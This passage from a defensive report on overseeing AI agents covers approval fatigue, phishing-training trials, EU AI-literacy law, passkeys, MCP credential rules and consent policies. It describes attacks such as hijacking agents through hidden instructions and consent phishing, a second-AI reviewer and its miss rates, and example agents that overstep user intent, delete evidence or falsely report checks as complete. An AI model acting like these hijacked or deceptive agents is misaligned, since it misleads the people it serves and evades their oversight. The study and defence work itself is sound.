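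Surveys suggest that many people know they aren't checking. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve them by default. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person who often skipped checks said, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good."

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than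 those who didn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also face more prompts.

### Why people stop looking

One reason is habituation, in which people gradually pay less attention to a signal that is repeated and usually harmless. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people habitually accept consent boxes that look like familiar boilerplate, and that the design of a browser warning strongly affects whether it works. Similarly, a thief who has somebody's password can keep sending login approval requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "yes" from habit or just to make them stop.

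A third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In Anthropic's test, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation is the most likely explanation, although testers who clicked without reading may also have got through more prompts and so made up more of the late results.

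People are also more likely to miss a threat when real threats are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When Wolfe and his co-workers reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove the effect, since radiologists and airport screeners show it too, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

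*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that when targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before they report one, because they expect to find nothing. They may also give up the search sooner, but they don't become much worse at telling a target from a harmless object.

Reading a request is different from searching an X-ray, so the 30% figure doesn't carry over directly. But a user who has approved 5,000 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and will probably want strong evidence before interrupting the work. Caruso and colleagues also cite several experiments in which the effect was stronger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Users of agents get a misleading version of this feedback, because nothing bad visibly happens after most approvals,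 including, at first, one that gives away a password.

### What careful reading would cost

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, its user spends 30 seconds on each, and one request in 10,000 is hostile. Thirty seconds is a reasonable guess, because the median decision in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much the prompt showed. The user then spends 50 minutes a day on approvals and meets a hostile request about once every 100 days. The reading time for each hostile request is

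10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours

If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, this costs $2,500. Even if the user catches every hostile request, reading everything is worthwhile only if each one would cost them more than $2,500. If they catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the loss from each would have to exceed about $18,000.

The burden also grows with the number of agents. Someone running three would need two and a half hours a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more work than people can properly review.

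Now suppose software lets the 98 safest requests in every 100 through and asks the user about the other two. The user reads 200 requests for each hostile one, which takes

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

or one minute a day. That is a huge saving, but it depends on all the hostile requests being among the riskiest two in 100. If only 80% of them are, the user spends 125 minutes for each hostile request they see, and the remaining 20% go through with nobody looking. An attacker who knows how the software sorts requests will try to make a hostile one look routine, like the report for the auditor.

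Sorting also raises the share of hostile requests among those the user reads from one in 10,000 to one in 200. That is still only half the 1% target frequency at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets.

### Asking less often

One way to sort actions is by whether someone can undo them. For example, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect the changes afterwards and usually restore an earlier version. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show more clearly whether an action can be undone.

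Read-only access can do irreversible harm if it exposes a secret. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Reading a password file changes nothing on the computer, but once a password has reached a stranger, its owner can only replace it. A sensible rule for sorting actions by reversibility would therefore treat any action that could expose a secret as irreversible.

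Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. In a second group, a language model handled eight of the 18 actions, and participants saw prompts only for the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the task. They still approved 46.1% of those seven, slightly more than the group that saw every prompt, though the difference could be due to chance. Sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which left little time for habituation, so cutting the number of prompts may help more over months of use.

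A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide most actions when prompted, and they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. People with stricter views had already blocked some actions with "never", so those who still saw prompts were probably more permissive. But this group also blocked the smallest share of excessive actions overall, 39.6% compared with 59.6% for people who decided on each action individually. Writing the rules may have made people feel safer than they were, as warnings did for some HAT-Lab participants.

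### Slowing people down

Briefly disabling the "allow" button stops people from clicking instantly, but it can't make them read the prompt. The evidence from visual search is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which a delay did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare), while Caruso and colleagues cite another in which delays reduced the shift in people's decision threshold. A ten-second delay on each of 100 prompts a day would add about 17 minutes, so delays make more sense for a handful of risky actions.

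Wolfe and his co-workers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was an occasional burst of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. It also made them report more targets that weren't there.

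Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit by scattering 50 extra targets through the task and giving feedback on each. Many airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and a company could plant harmless test requests among its approval prompts. But the benefit was largest for the kind of target planted most often, and Becker and colleagues suggest that it may not extend to targets that look different. Employees who practise on commands that delete files might therefore get no better at noticing a request that exposes a password.

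Another approach is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that force people to think, known as cognitive forcing functions. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings.

Before showing what an agent proposes to pay a supplier, software could require the finance operator to enter the amount and account number from the company's own records. If those records are accurate, this would expose a false invoice. The check works because the operator has an independent source for the answer. A user judging an unfamiliar command usually has no such source, and nobody could do this check 100 times a day.

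### Better descriptions, and the trouble with explanations

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when the approval prompt gives them more information. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
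| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the fourth design stated that the agent had built the attachment from the individual invoice lines. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% when Hossain and colleagues rearranged the same facts could be due to chance.

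With the best design, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half the requests were unsafe and they had no other work to finish. The statements they read were also always correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to produce such statements, it detected 89.2% of violations, so some real prompts would give no sign of a problem.

Approval prompts should use explanations more cautiously than facts. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely on a system too much unless the explanations also made its answers easier to check. They also cite work in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but gave them false confidence. Explanations did help people with the law-school admission questions, but a hijacked agent would be explaining its own request. The prompt should therefore take its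 facts from a record that the agent cannot edit, as in Hossain and colleagues' design.

### A second AI as the reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews the riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges dangerous. In the test with 1,053 people, this reviewer blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Only six testers refused a command that the reviewer would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

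The reviewer performs less well on real mistakes. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, if one request in 10,000 is hostile, there would be about 40 false alarms for every hostile request. The agent can often find another way to do the task after a false alarm, so the user doesn't have to deal with all 40.

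Tests with deliberate attacks gave mixed results. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows little about what the reviewer adds. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find the reviewer's weaknesses. The reviewer still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it.

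An AI reviewer is useful only if the agent can't persuade it to approve actions it should block. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and webpages it has read. This shields the reviewer from persuasive excuses and most hidden instructions, but also removes context that might have helped. Another disadvantage is that an attacker who finds a way past a shared reviewer can try the same method on every customer.

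### When approval is still worth asking for

The AI reviewer's mistakes are one of the better arguments for keeping people involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already agreed to the action. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not have meant that the agent could overwrite the project's history. An approval prompt is an easy way to check, because only the user knows what they meant.

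Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes actions carefully themselves, such as changes to important live systems, rather than rely on auto mode. That advice is compatible with its test results. The testers did badly at spotting one dangerous command among many routine ones, but that doesn't show how they would do with a single prompt a week about a large payment. No experiment described here tested prompts that rare, so the case for using them rests partly on judgement, with some support from the modest benefit of HAT-Lab's interrupting alert.

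People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong, and argues against rules that require approval for every action.

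Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but an agent can send a password before anyone stops it. It is therefore still worth making the agent wait for approval before it exposes secrets, grants access to an account or pays somebody new. An employer can't take a logged approval as proof that anyone checked, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

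## Does training staff help?

If most people approve a dangerous command when an agent asks them to, employers will naturally want to train them. Employers have the most experience with phishing training, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of employees. In the largest randomised trials, it changed behaviour very little, and in one trial it made people more likely to fall for phishing.

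### Two large trials

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. The employer randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Every employee received one fake phishing email a month. Those who clicked the link saw their group's training page or, in the control group, an error message.

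An average of about 14% of the control group clicked across the ten emails, compared with about 12% of the trained groups. The 1.7-percentage-point difference is statistically reliable but small. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about a suspended Outlook account got clicks from 1.8% of people, while one about vacation policy got clicks from 30.8%.

People completed only 24% of the training sessions, and over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. All employees also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

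*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password on a fake site. This half went on to commit 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 in the half that got no training.

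The training page may have reassured people. Of those who remembered seeing it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. Warnings about their assistant also reassured some HAT-Lab participants. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited to answer the questionnaire completed it, so this explanation is tentative.

A short warning above the email worked much better than training, cutting dangerous actions by two thirds. But the company put these warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so employees could have learned that a warning always meant phishing. A real filter would also flag some legitimate emails.

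### Why other trials found more benefit

In *Phishing feedback*, Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024) report a much larger effect from a similar method. At an American health company, half of the employees who fell for a first simulated phishing email immediately saw a page explaining their mistake. Two weeks later, 40% of them fell for a second email, compared with 50% of those who had seen no explanation.

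Much of the difference between Bender and colleagues' result and Ho and colleagues' comes from who each average includes. Only about 9% of Bender and colleagues' participants fell for the first email, so a ten-point improvement among them amounts to less than one point across the whole workforce. Ho and colleagues' 1.7 points is an average over everyone, including people who never clicked and so never saw the training.

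Two weeks is also a short delay. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which security quiz scores had fallen to their pre-training level four or five months later, and another study in which the benefit was gone after one month.

Staff can appear to improve when the test emails have only become easier to spot. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of a year of continuous training. But at UC San Diego Health, replacing the vacation email with the Outlook one would have produced a much bigger fall even if nobody had learned anything. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs a control group that receives the same emails.

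Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, measured difficulty directly, using a scale from the US standards agency NIST. At a financial technology firm, 7.0% of employees clicked on easy emails and 15.0% on hard ones. Mandatory training beforehand, with or without interactive exercises, had no significant effect. The title overstates this result a little, because only 462 of the 12,511 employees were in the untrained group. With a click rate of around 10%, chance alone could move that group's result by nearly three percentage points either way. The trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

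Researchers also disagree about what counts as failing a phishing test. Ho and colleagues counted clicks, while Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (*Informing, simulating experience, or both*, 2019) counted how many of more than 10,000 employees at a Dutch ministry gave away their password, which is the better measure for credential theft. In this experiment, the most encouraging of the large ones, information about phishing and the experience of a simulated attack each reduced that share substantially, but combining them brought no further gain.

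An employer that measures only clicks on phishing emails can't tell how many passwords it would have lost. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing simulations at an American university. People clicked on 12.5% of the emails but submitted credentials in only 3.0% of cases where the simulation recorded submissions. In Lain and colleagues' trial, nearly three quarters of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action, although that share is too high because the company couldn't count people who only opened an attachment.

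Studies of training tend to show larger gains in what people know than in what they do. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training and found that it improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.02), a large effect. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be useful or nil. Schöni (2025) found that personalised training worked especially well, but measured this with a proficiency score that combined detection, knowledge and attitudes.

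### Can better training do more?

At UC San Diego Health, people who had completed an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who had received one without completing it. Completing the static pages showed no such benefit. This is a reasonable argument for interactive training, because if people who finish optional exercises were simply more conscientious, those who finished the static pages should have done better too. Only a trial in which everyone finished the training could settle the question.

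Reminders may help staff nearly as much as training does. Ho and colleagues describe a later trial by Lain and others, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning employees of consequences if they failed again. Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested a message at a Norwegian hospital that confronted staff with the gap between their beliefs about security and their behaviour. Of the 32 people who saw the message, 14 then clicked on a simulated phishing email, compared with 22 of the 34 who had not seen it. With groups that small, the difference could be due to chance.

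Even good phishing training may not carry over to AI assistants. It teaches people to look for signs that an assistant's summary can leave out, such as the sender's address. Employees at UC San Diego Health already distrusted emails about suspended accounts. They might be less suspicious of the same claim when their own assistant passes it on, but none of these trials tested that.

### Training people to question a machine

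Research on automation bias is closer to the problem of a misleading assistant. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) reports that participants who learned about automation bias made fewer commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but no fewer omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). This is likely because an instruction gives people something to check, whereas a silent system gives them no reason to look. In the same experiment, neither working with a second person nor seeing the word "Verify" reduced errors.

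This is fairly encouraging for preventing credential theft, because an assistant's request for a password is an instruction, and complying with it is more like a commission error, the kind that training reduced. Training would probably help less against HAT-Lab's mail assistant, which deleted the evidence.

Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier experiment with airline pilots, accountability had no significant effect. Pilots may already feel accountable, in which case telling them again would add little. The same could be true of a finance operator who approves payments under her own name.

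Training can also let people experience the system's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly. With only 24 participants, the experiment is weak evidence that such training would lead fewer people to follow wrong advice.

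An employer could copy this method by having its AI assistant occasionally make a harmless fake request for a password. As with planted targets in visual search, what employees learn may not carry over to other kinds of request. Frequent fake requests could also make employees distrust an assistant that is usually right.

Both kinds of training depend on having something reliable to check. Skitka's participants had accurate gauges, and Bahner's could inspect the process itself. Someone whose assistant reports that a login has expired may have nothing like this to check, unless they know to open the real site. Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their course, but since all of them took it, we can't tell how much it helped.

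### Does being fooled once make people careful?

Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", in which people experience an attack safely and then learn what happened. They report that over 90% said they would be more cautious afterwards, but the paper is inconsistent about whom this figure covers. It describes them in one place as people who noticed a risk and in another as people the assistant had deceived.

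In either case, the figure measures what participants said they intended to do, when they had just learned about the attack and knew what a sensible person ought to say. Li and colleagues didn't test them again later. Baillon and colleagues' experiment supports the idea better, because employees who had been through a simulated attack actually gave away fewer passwords.

Experience with simulated phishing emails doesn't always make people less likely to click. In Hydari and colleagues' data, people who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap exists because some people are consistently more likely to click. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page still raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

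This effect largely disappeared with pages that urged people to report suspicious email, and was slightly stronger with pages that marked the warning signs in the email. The university didn't assign the pages at random, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people benefit more from knowing what to do than from more training in spotting fake emails.

Researchers could test HAT-Lab as a training tool by inviting its participants back a month later, along with people who had never seen it, and giving both groups a mix of honest and compromised assistants. Including honest assistants would show whether people had learned to recognise attacks or only to suspect every assistant.

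### Rules that work without spotting the lie

Training can also teach rules that people follow whether or not a request seems honest. An employee who never types her password into a chat won't give it to a chatbot, however convincingly it asks. Researchers have tested parts of the four rules below, but apparently not with employees whose own assistant was misleading them.

A written warning made no difference in the nearest thing to a direct test, which Bender and colleagues describe. Researchers gave some visitors to a Dutch shopping district a leaflet that said "Never share personal or banking information with anyone!" They then asked visitors with and without the leaflet for nine digits of their bank account number. Across all groups, 43.5% provided the digits. The leaflet's rule was probably too broad to follow, since people have to share bank details to get paid. Specific warnings worked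 better in the experiment with AI callers, where the strongest one more than halved the share of "secretaries" who gave away the password.

Employees will learn to ignore the rule if they must break it to use approved tools, such as genuine Copilot Studio agents that need a sign-in number. Employers should choose tools that accept secrets only through a login page or a password manager, or have the IT department set the tools up.

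Staff can be taught to start logins themselves. When an assistant reports that an account needs attention, the user opens the site from a bookmark or types its address. If the problem is real, the site will normally show it. This would have protected the woman in the mail example. It doesn't protect someone who then approves a malicious application on a genuine consent screen, so employees should also start new application connections themselves, which they can do from a list their employer has approved. None of the trials in this section tested this rule.

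Staff can be taught a rule to confirm unusual requests through another channel. Like Hofling's nurses, people often fail to do this unprompted. Some evidence suggests that delay alone can defeat an attacker, since many of the secretaries who kept their secret from the AI caller had just put the request off. But this doesn't show whether teaching the rule would make more people follow it.

**Staff should be able to report mistakes without fear of a penalty.** Reporting is the best tested of these habits. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious email, and employees kept using it throughout the 15-month study. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30–40% within half an hour. Employees who were told that an email they had reported was malicious went on to report more. Rozema and Davis found that in 36–55% of cases, depending on the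 group, somebody reported an email before anyone in that group clicked on it. One employee's report can therefore protect colleagues who would have been fooled.

Victims report much less often. Of Lain and colleagues' untrained participants who took the dangerous step, only 6% reported the email immediately. Promising not to punish people might raise that figure, though these trials did not test such a promise. Punishment can reduce mistakes, at least for a while. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment at a manufacturing company in which employees who fell for a fake email lost network access, had to explain themselves in writing and were told that their annual review might suffer. Their failure rate on a second test was 25 percentage points lower than that of employees who had escaped punishment. But an employee who expects such treatment has a strong reason to hide a mistake, and a thief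 can keep using a stolen token until somebody cancels it. An employer that wants to hear about thefts quickly should probably not punish victims, even if a few more employees then fall for malicious emails.

These rules are short enough to teach on an employee's first day, which may be when they matter most. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but were the victims of about a quarter of successful phishing attempts.

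### What European law requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, gives organisations in the European Union a legal duty to address their staff's understanding of AI. It covers both providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains that the article originally required measures to ensure, as far as possible, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among relevant staff.

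The EU has since weakened that wording. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, taking into account people's knowledge and experience, how the organisation will use the system, and whom it will affect. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

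The duty applies to organisations of every size, including those that only use a chatbot, and extends to contractors who operate AI on their behalf. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, organisations need no standard course, certificate or AI officer. The regulator recommends that they keep records of any measures they take, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

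Article 4 has no specific provisions on phishing or passwords, but the German guidance calls for organisations to consider the risks of the system they use. A company whose agents read email therefore has good reason to cover requests for credentials in its training. But attendance records are weak evidence that employees would refuse such a request.

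## Which controls still work when the person has been deceived?

In 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages linking to a fake company login page, and three of them typed in their passwords. The attacker still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare also required a hardware security key, a small device that works only on the real site. At about the same time, attackers used a very similar method on Twilio, a communications company, and reached customer data.

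A control is strong against deception if it doesn't depend on the user spotting the lie. Cloudflare's keys worked the same way for the three employees who believed the message as for everyone else. A warning is much weaker, because the user has to read it, believe it and act on it. A rule such as "always phone back before paying a new account" falls in between, because employees have to follow it but don't need to suspect anything.

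### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The user's device creates the pair when the user registers with a site. The site receives the public key, while the private key stays on the device or in the user's password manager. Each login then works as follows:

1. The site sends the browser a challenge, which is a random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser notes the domain it is really connected to, such as example.com, and looks for a passkey that belongs to that domain.
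3. The user unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the domain.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the domain are its own.

If the woman in the mail example believes the false warning and follows the link, her browser will find no passkey for the fake domain. The criminal could fetch a fresh challenge from the real site and pass it to her, but the browser would still record the fake domain. She also can't read the private key out to "IT support" or paste it into a chat, because she has never seen it. A one-time code, however, works for anyone who types it into the real site before it expires.

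Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing attack on the work accounts of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. Like passkeys, these keys bind a login to a domain. Google was reporting on its own security and could count only the attacks it detected, but the result is far better than any training trial has produced.

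Passkeys protect an account only if there is no easier way in. If the site still accepts a password, an attacker can use a fake page to tell the user that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password instead. An employer that introduces passkeys therefore also has to turn off password login. Malware can also copy the session cookie after a genuine login, as the fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads did.

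Passkeys don't stop consent phishing either. In the CoPhish attack, the employee signs in with her passkey on Microsoft's real site and then clicks "Accept" on the attacker's request for permissions.

### Keeping secrets out of the chat

Some tools still need an API key or a password, and an assistant that asks for one in the chat gets its users into the dangerous habit of sharing credentials there. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Its *Elicitation* (2026) forbids tools to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials through ordinary forms. Tools must send the user to a separate web page instead.

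Suppose an employee asks her AI assistant to file her expenses. The connector, the program that links the assistant to the expenses service, needs her API key, so it sends the assistant a web address and a short explanation. The assistant's application must show her the full address and which connector sent the request, and may open the page only if she agrees. It must open the page in a window whose contents neither it nor the language model can read. She types the key there, and the connector stores it. The only information the application gets is that she agreed to open the page.

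If an outsider later hijacks the assistant, its conversation history contains no key to steal. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for linking coding agents to code editors, has adapted the same rules.

The separate window keeps the secret from the agent, but a malicious connector could send the employee to a fake page, and she would have to notice the wrong address herself. The connector could also ignore the standard and ask for the key in the chat. The rule still helps, because employers can truthfully tell staff that no legitimate tool will ask for a secret in a form or a chat. It still lets connectors use forms for names and email addresses, so it does little to stop chatbots from collecting personal details.

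An attacker can exploit a legitimate connector without showing the victim anything false. The attacker starts connecting their own account to, say, a file-storage service, but sends the resulting link to a colleague. The colleague approves what looks like a routine connection, and the connector attaches the colleague's access token to the attacker's account. The standard requires the connector to confirm that the person who opens the link is the person who started the request, for instance by checking the login cookie in the browser. This control is strong because it works even if the colleague suspects nothing.

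An application may support forms but not separate windows, and a connector must not send it a type of request it can't handle. Vercel, a web-hosting company, notes that an agent with no way to ask for what it needs "stalls or invents an answer". A developer in a hurry might work around this by telling users to paste the key into the chat.

The standard also protects programs' own credentials. According to a list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026), an application must not reuse credentials from one login service with another, so a hostile service shouldn't receive credentials that a genuine one issued.

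Agents that browse the web can hand the login back to the user. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, asked users to take over the browser when a site wanted a password, and OpenAI said it collected nothing they typed during the handover. Password managers also protect the password by filling it in only on the domain where the user saved it. But once the user has logged in, the agent has access to the account, and hidden instructions can still make it misuse that access even though it can't reveal the password.

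### Limiting what a token can do

An employer can limit what a thief can do with an agent's token by giving the token few permissions and making it expire quickly. A scheduling assistant, for example, might get a token that can only read one calendar for an hour. Those limits still apply when the thief has deceived the user.

A token stolen at a random moment in its lifetime has, on average, half that lifetime left, which is half an hour for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day one. A thief who receives the token as soon as the service issues it, as in CoPhish, gets the full lifetime. A short lifetime achieves little if the application can keep renewing its access, so the employer has to limit renewal too.

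Short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials for each agent limit the loss after every earlier safeguard has failed. LatticeFlow, which sells tools for evaluating AI, recommends them as a control for a different OWASP entry, on the abuse of identity and privilege.

Some permissions are broader than they sound. Permission to read email, for instance, includes password-reset messages from other services. An agent that only needs to summarise newsletters would be safer with access to a single folder or a separate address.

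### Who may approve an application?

An employer can also take the decision away from the person the attacker is trying to deceive. In Microsoft's cloud, a consent policy sets which permissions ordinary employees may grant to an application. For any other permission, the employee has to refer the request to an administrator, even if she is convinced the application is genuine.

Microsoft has since closed most of the gaps in its default consent policy that Datadog found in October 2025. Microsoft announced in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* that access to mail, Teams chats and meetings would need an administrator's consent. A May 2026 table in Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* lists 36 permissions that employees can't grant under the default. Microsoft blocked four in August 2025 and 24 in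 November 2025, and planned to block the remaining eight, which cover contacts, tasks and similar data, from June 2026.

Two permissions from Datadog's test appear on neither Topedia's list nor Microsoft's own. Notes.ReadWrite, which lets an application read and change OneNote notes, is one that Datadog had expected to remain open. Datadog had expected Microsoft to restrict the other, Mail.Send, which lets an application send email in the user's name. Under the default as listed in May 2026, an employee could apparently still let an application send email as her, but not read her inbox. That would let a criminal send her colleagues a false invoice from her real address.

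The new default also leaves out some organisations and applications. It doesn't apply to organisations that wrote their own policies, and those policies may be weaker. Microsoft (2026) says that existing consents remain in force, so a malicious application that an employee approved in 2024 may still have access to her mail. An administrator has to find and remove it. Microsoft also lets employees connect six popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird.

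Administrators who manage applications remain exempt from the policy. Datadog Security Labs recommends making sure they know this. That is sensible, but it relies on them to spot a malicious request. It would be safer to give fewer people the role and require a colleague's approval each time someone activates it. Datadog also recommends stopping ordinary employees from registering applications, which would make it harder to use CoPhish against colleagues. It advises monitoring the audit logs for new consents and for changes to the sign-in steps of Copilot Studio agents.

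Official advice differs on who should approve third-party applications. Maester, a tool for testing Microsoft security settings, reports that Microsoft recommends letting users approve selected permissions for applications from verified publishers. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, says that only administrators should approve third-party applications. CISA's rule protects better against deception, but it sends every request to a few administrators. If they receive dozens a day and nearly all are harmless, they may start approving them as automatically as people approve a coding agent's commands.

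### Agent accounts and records

When an agent acts through an employee's own account, the logs may not show whether the employee or the agent took an action. A registered agent identity gives the agent a separate account, so an administrator can see its permissions, follow its sign-ins and disable it without locking the employee out.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes how this works in Microsoft's system. Administrators get an inventory of agents and their blueprints, and sign-in logs in the same format as those for ordinary applications. In July 2026, Microsoft still allowed some permissions that let an agent change any user's login credentials, and its automatic detection of risky agents was offline.

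Registration also doesn't make an agent trustworthy. If another company made the blueprint, that company holds the credentials, and anyone who steals them can control the agents in every customer's system. Datadog recommends creating the blueprint locally where possible and replacing its password-like secrets with certificates or something else that is harder to leak.

Sign-in logs would show that the finance assistant in the OWASP example opened the payment system, but not that it told the operator "validation complete", so an investigator needs a record of the conversation. Velida's *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents* describes a health-data agent that saves every question and reply, with the time and the names of the tools the agent used. If the agent gives specific health figures without having used any tools, it almost certainly invented them. Similarly, a finance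 assistant that reports a completed check without having opened the supplier's record should trigger an alert.

The software that runs the agent has to write this record, because a hijacked agent could falsify its own. Velida notes that administrators could alter the stored conversations, and recommends storage that allows new entries but no changes. Full records reduce privacy, since they contain whatever people told the agent. If someone has pasted a password into the chat, an attacker could also steal it from the log.

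### The Arup payment

None of these technical controls prevents an employee from using their own login to send money to a criminal. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts.

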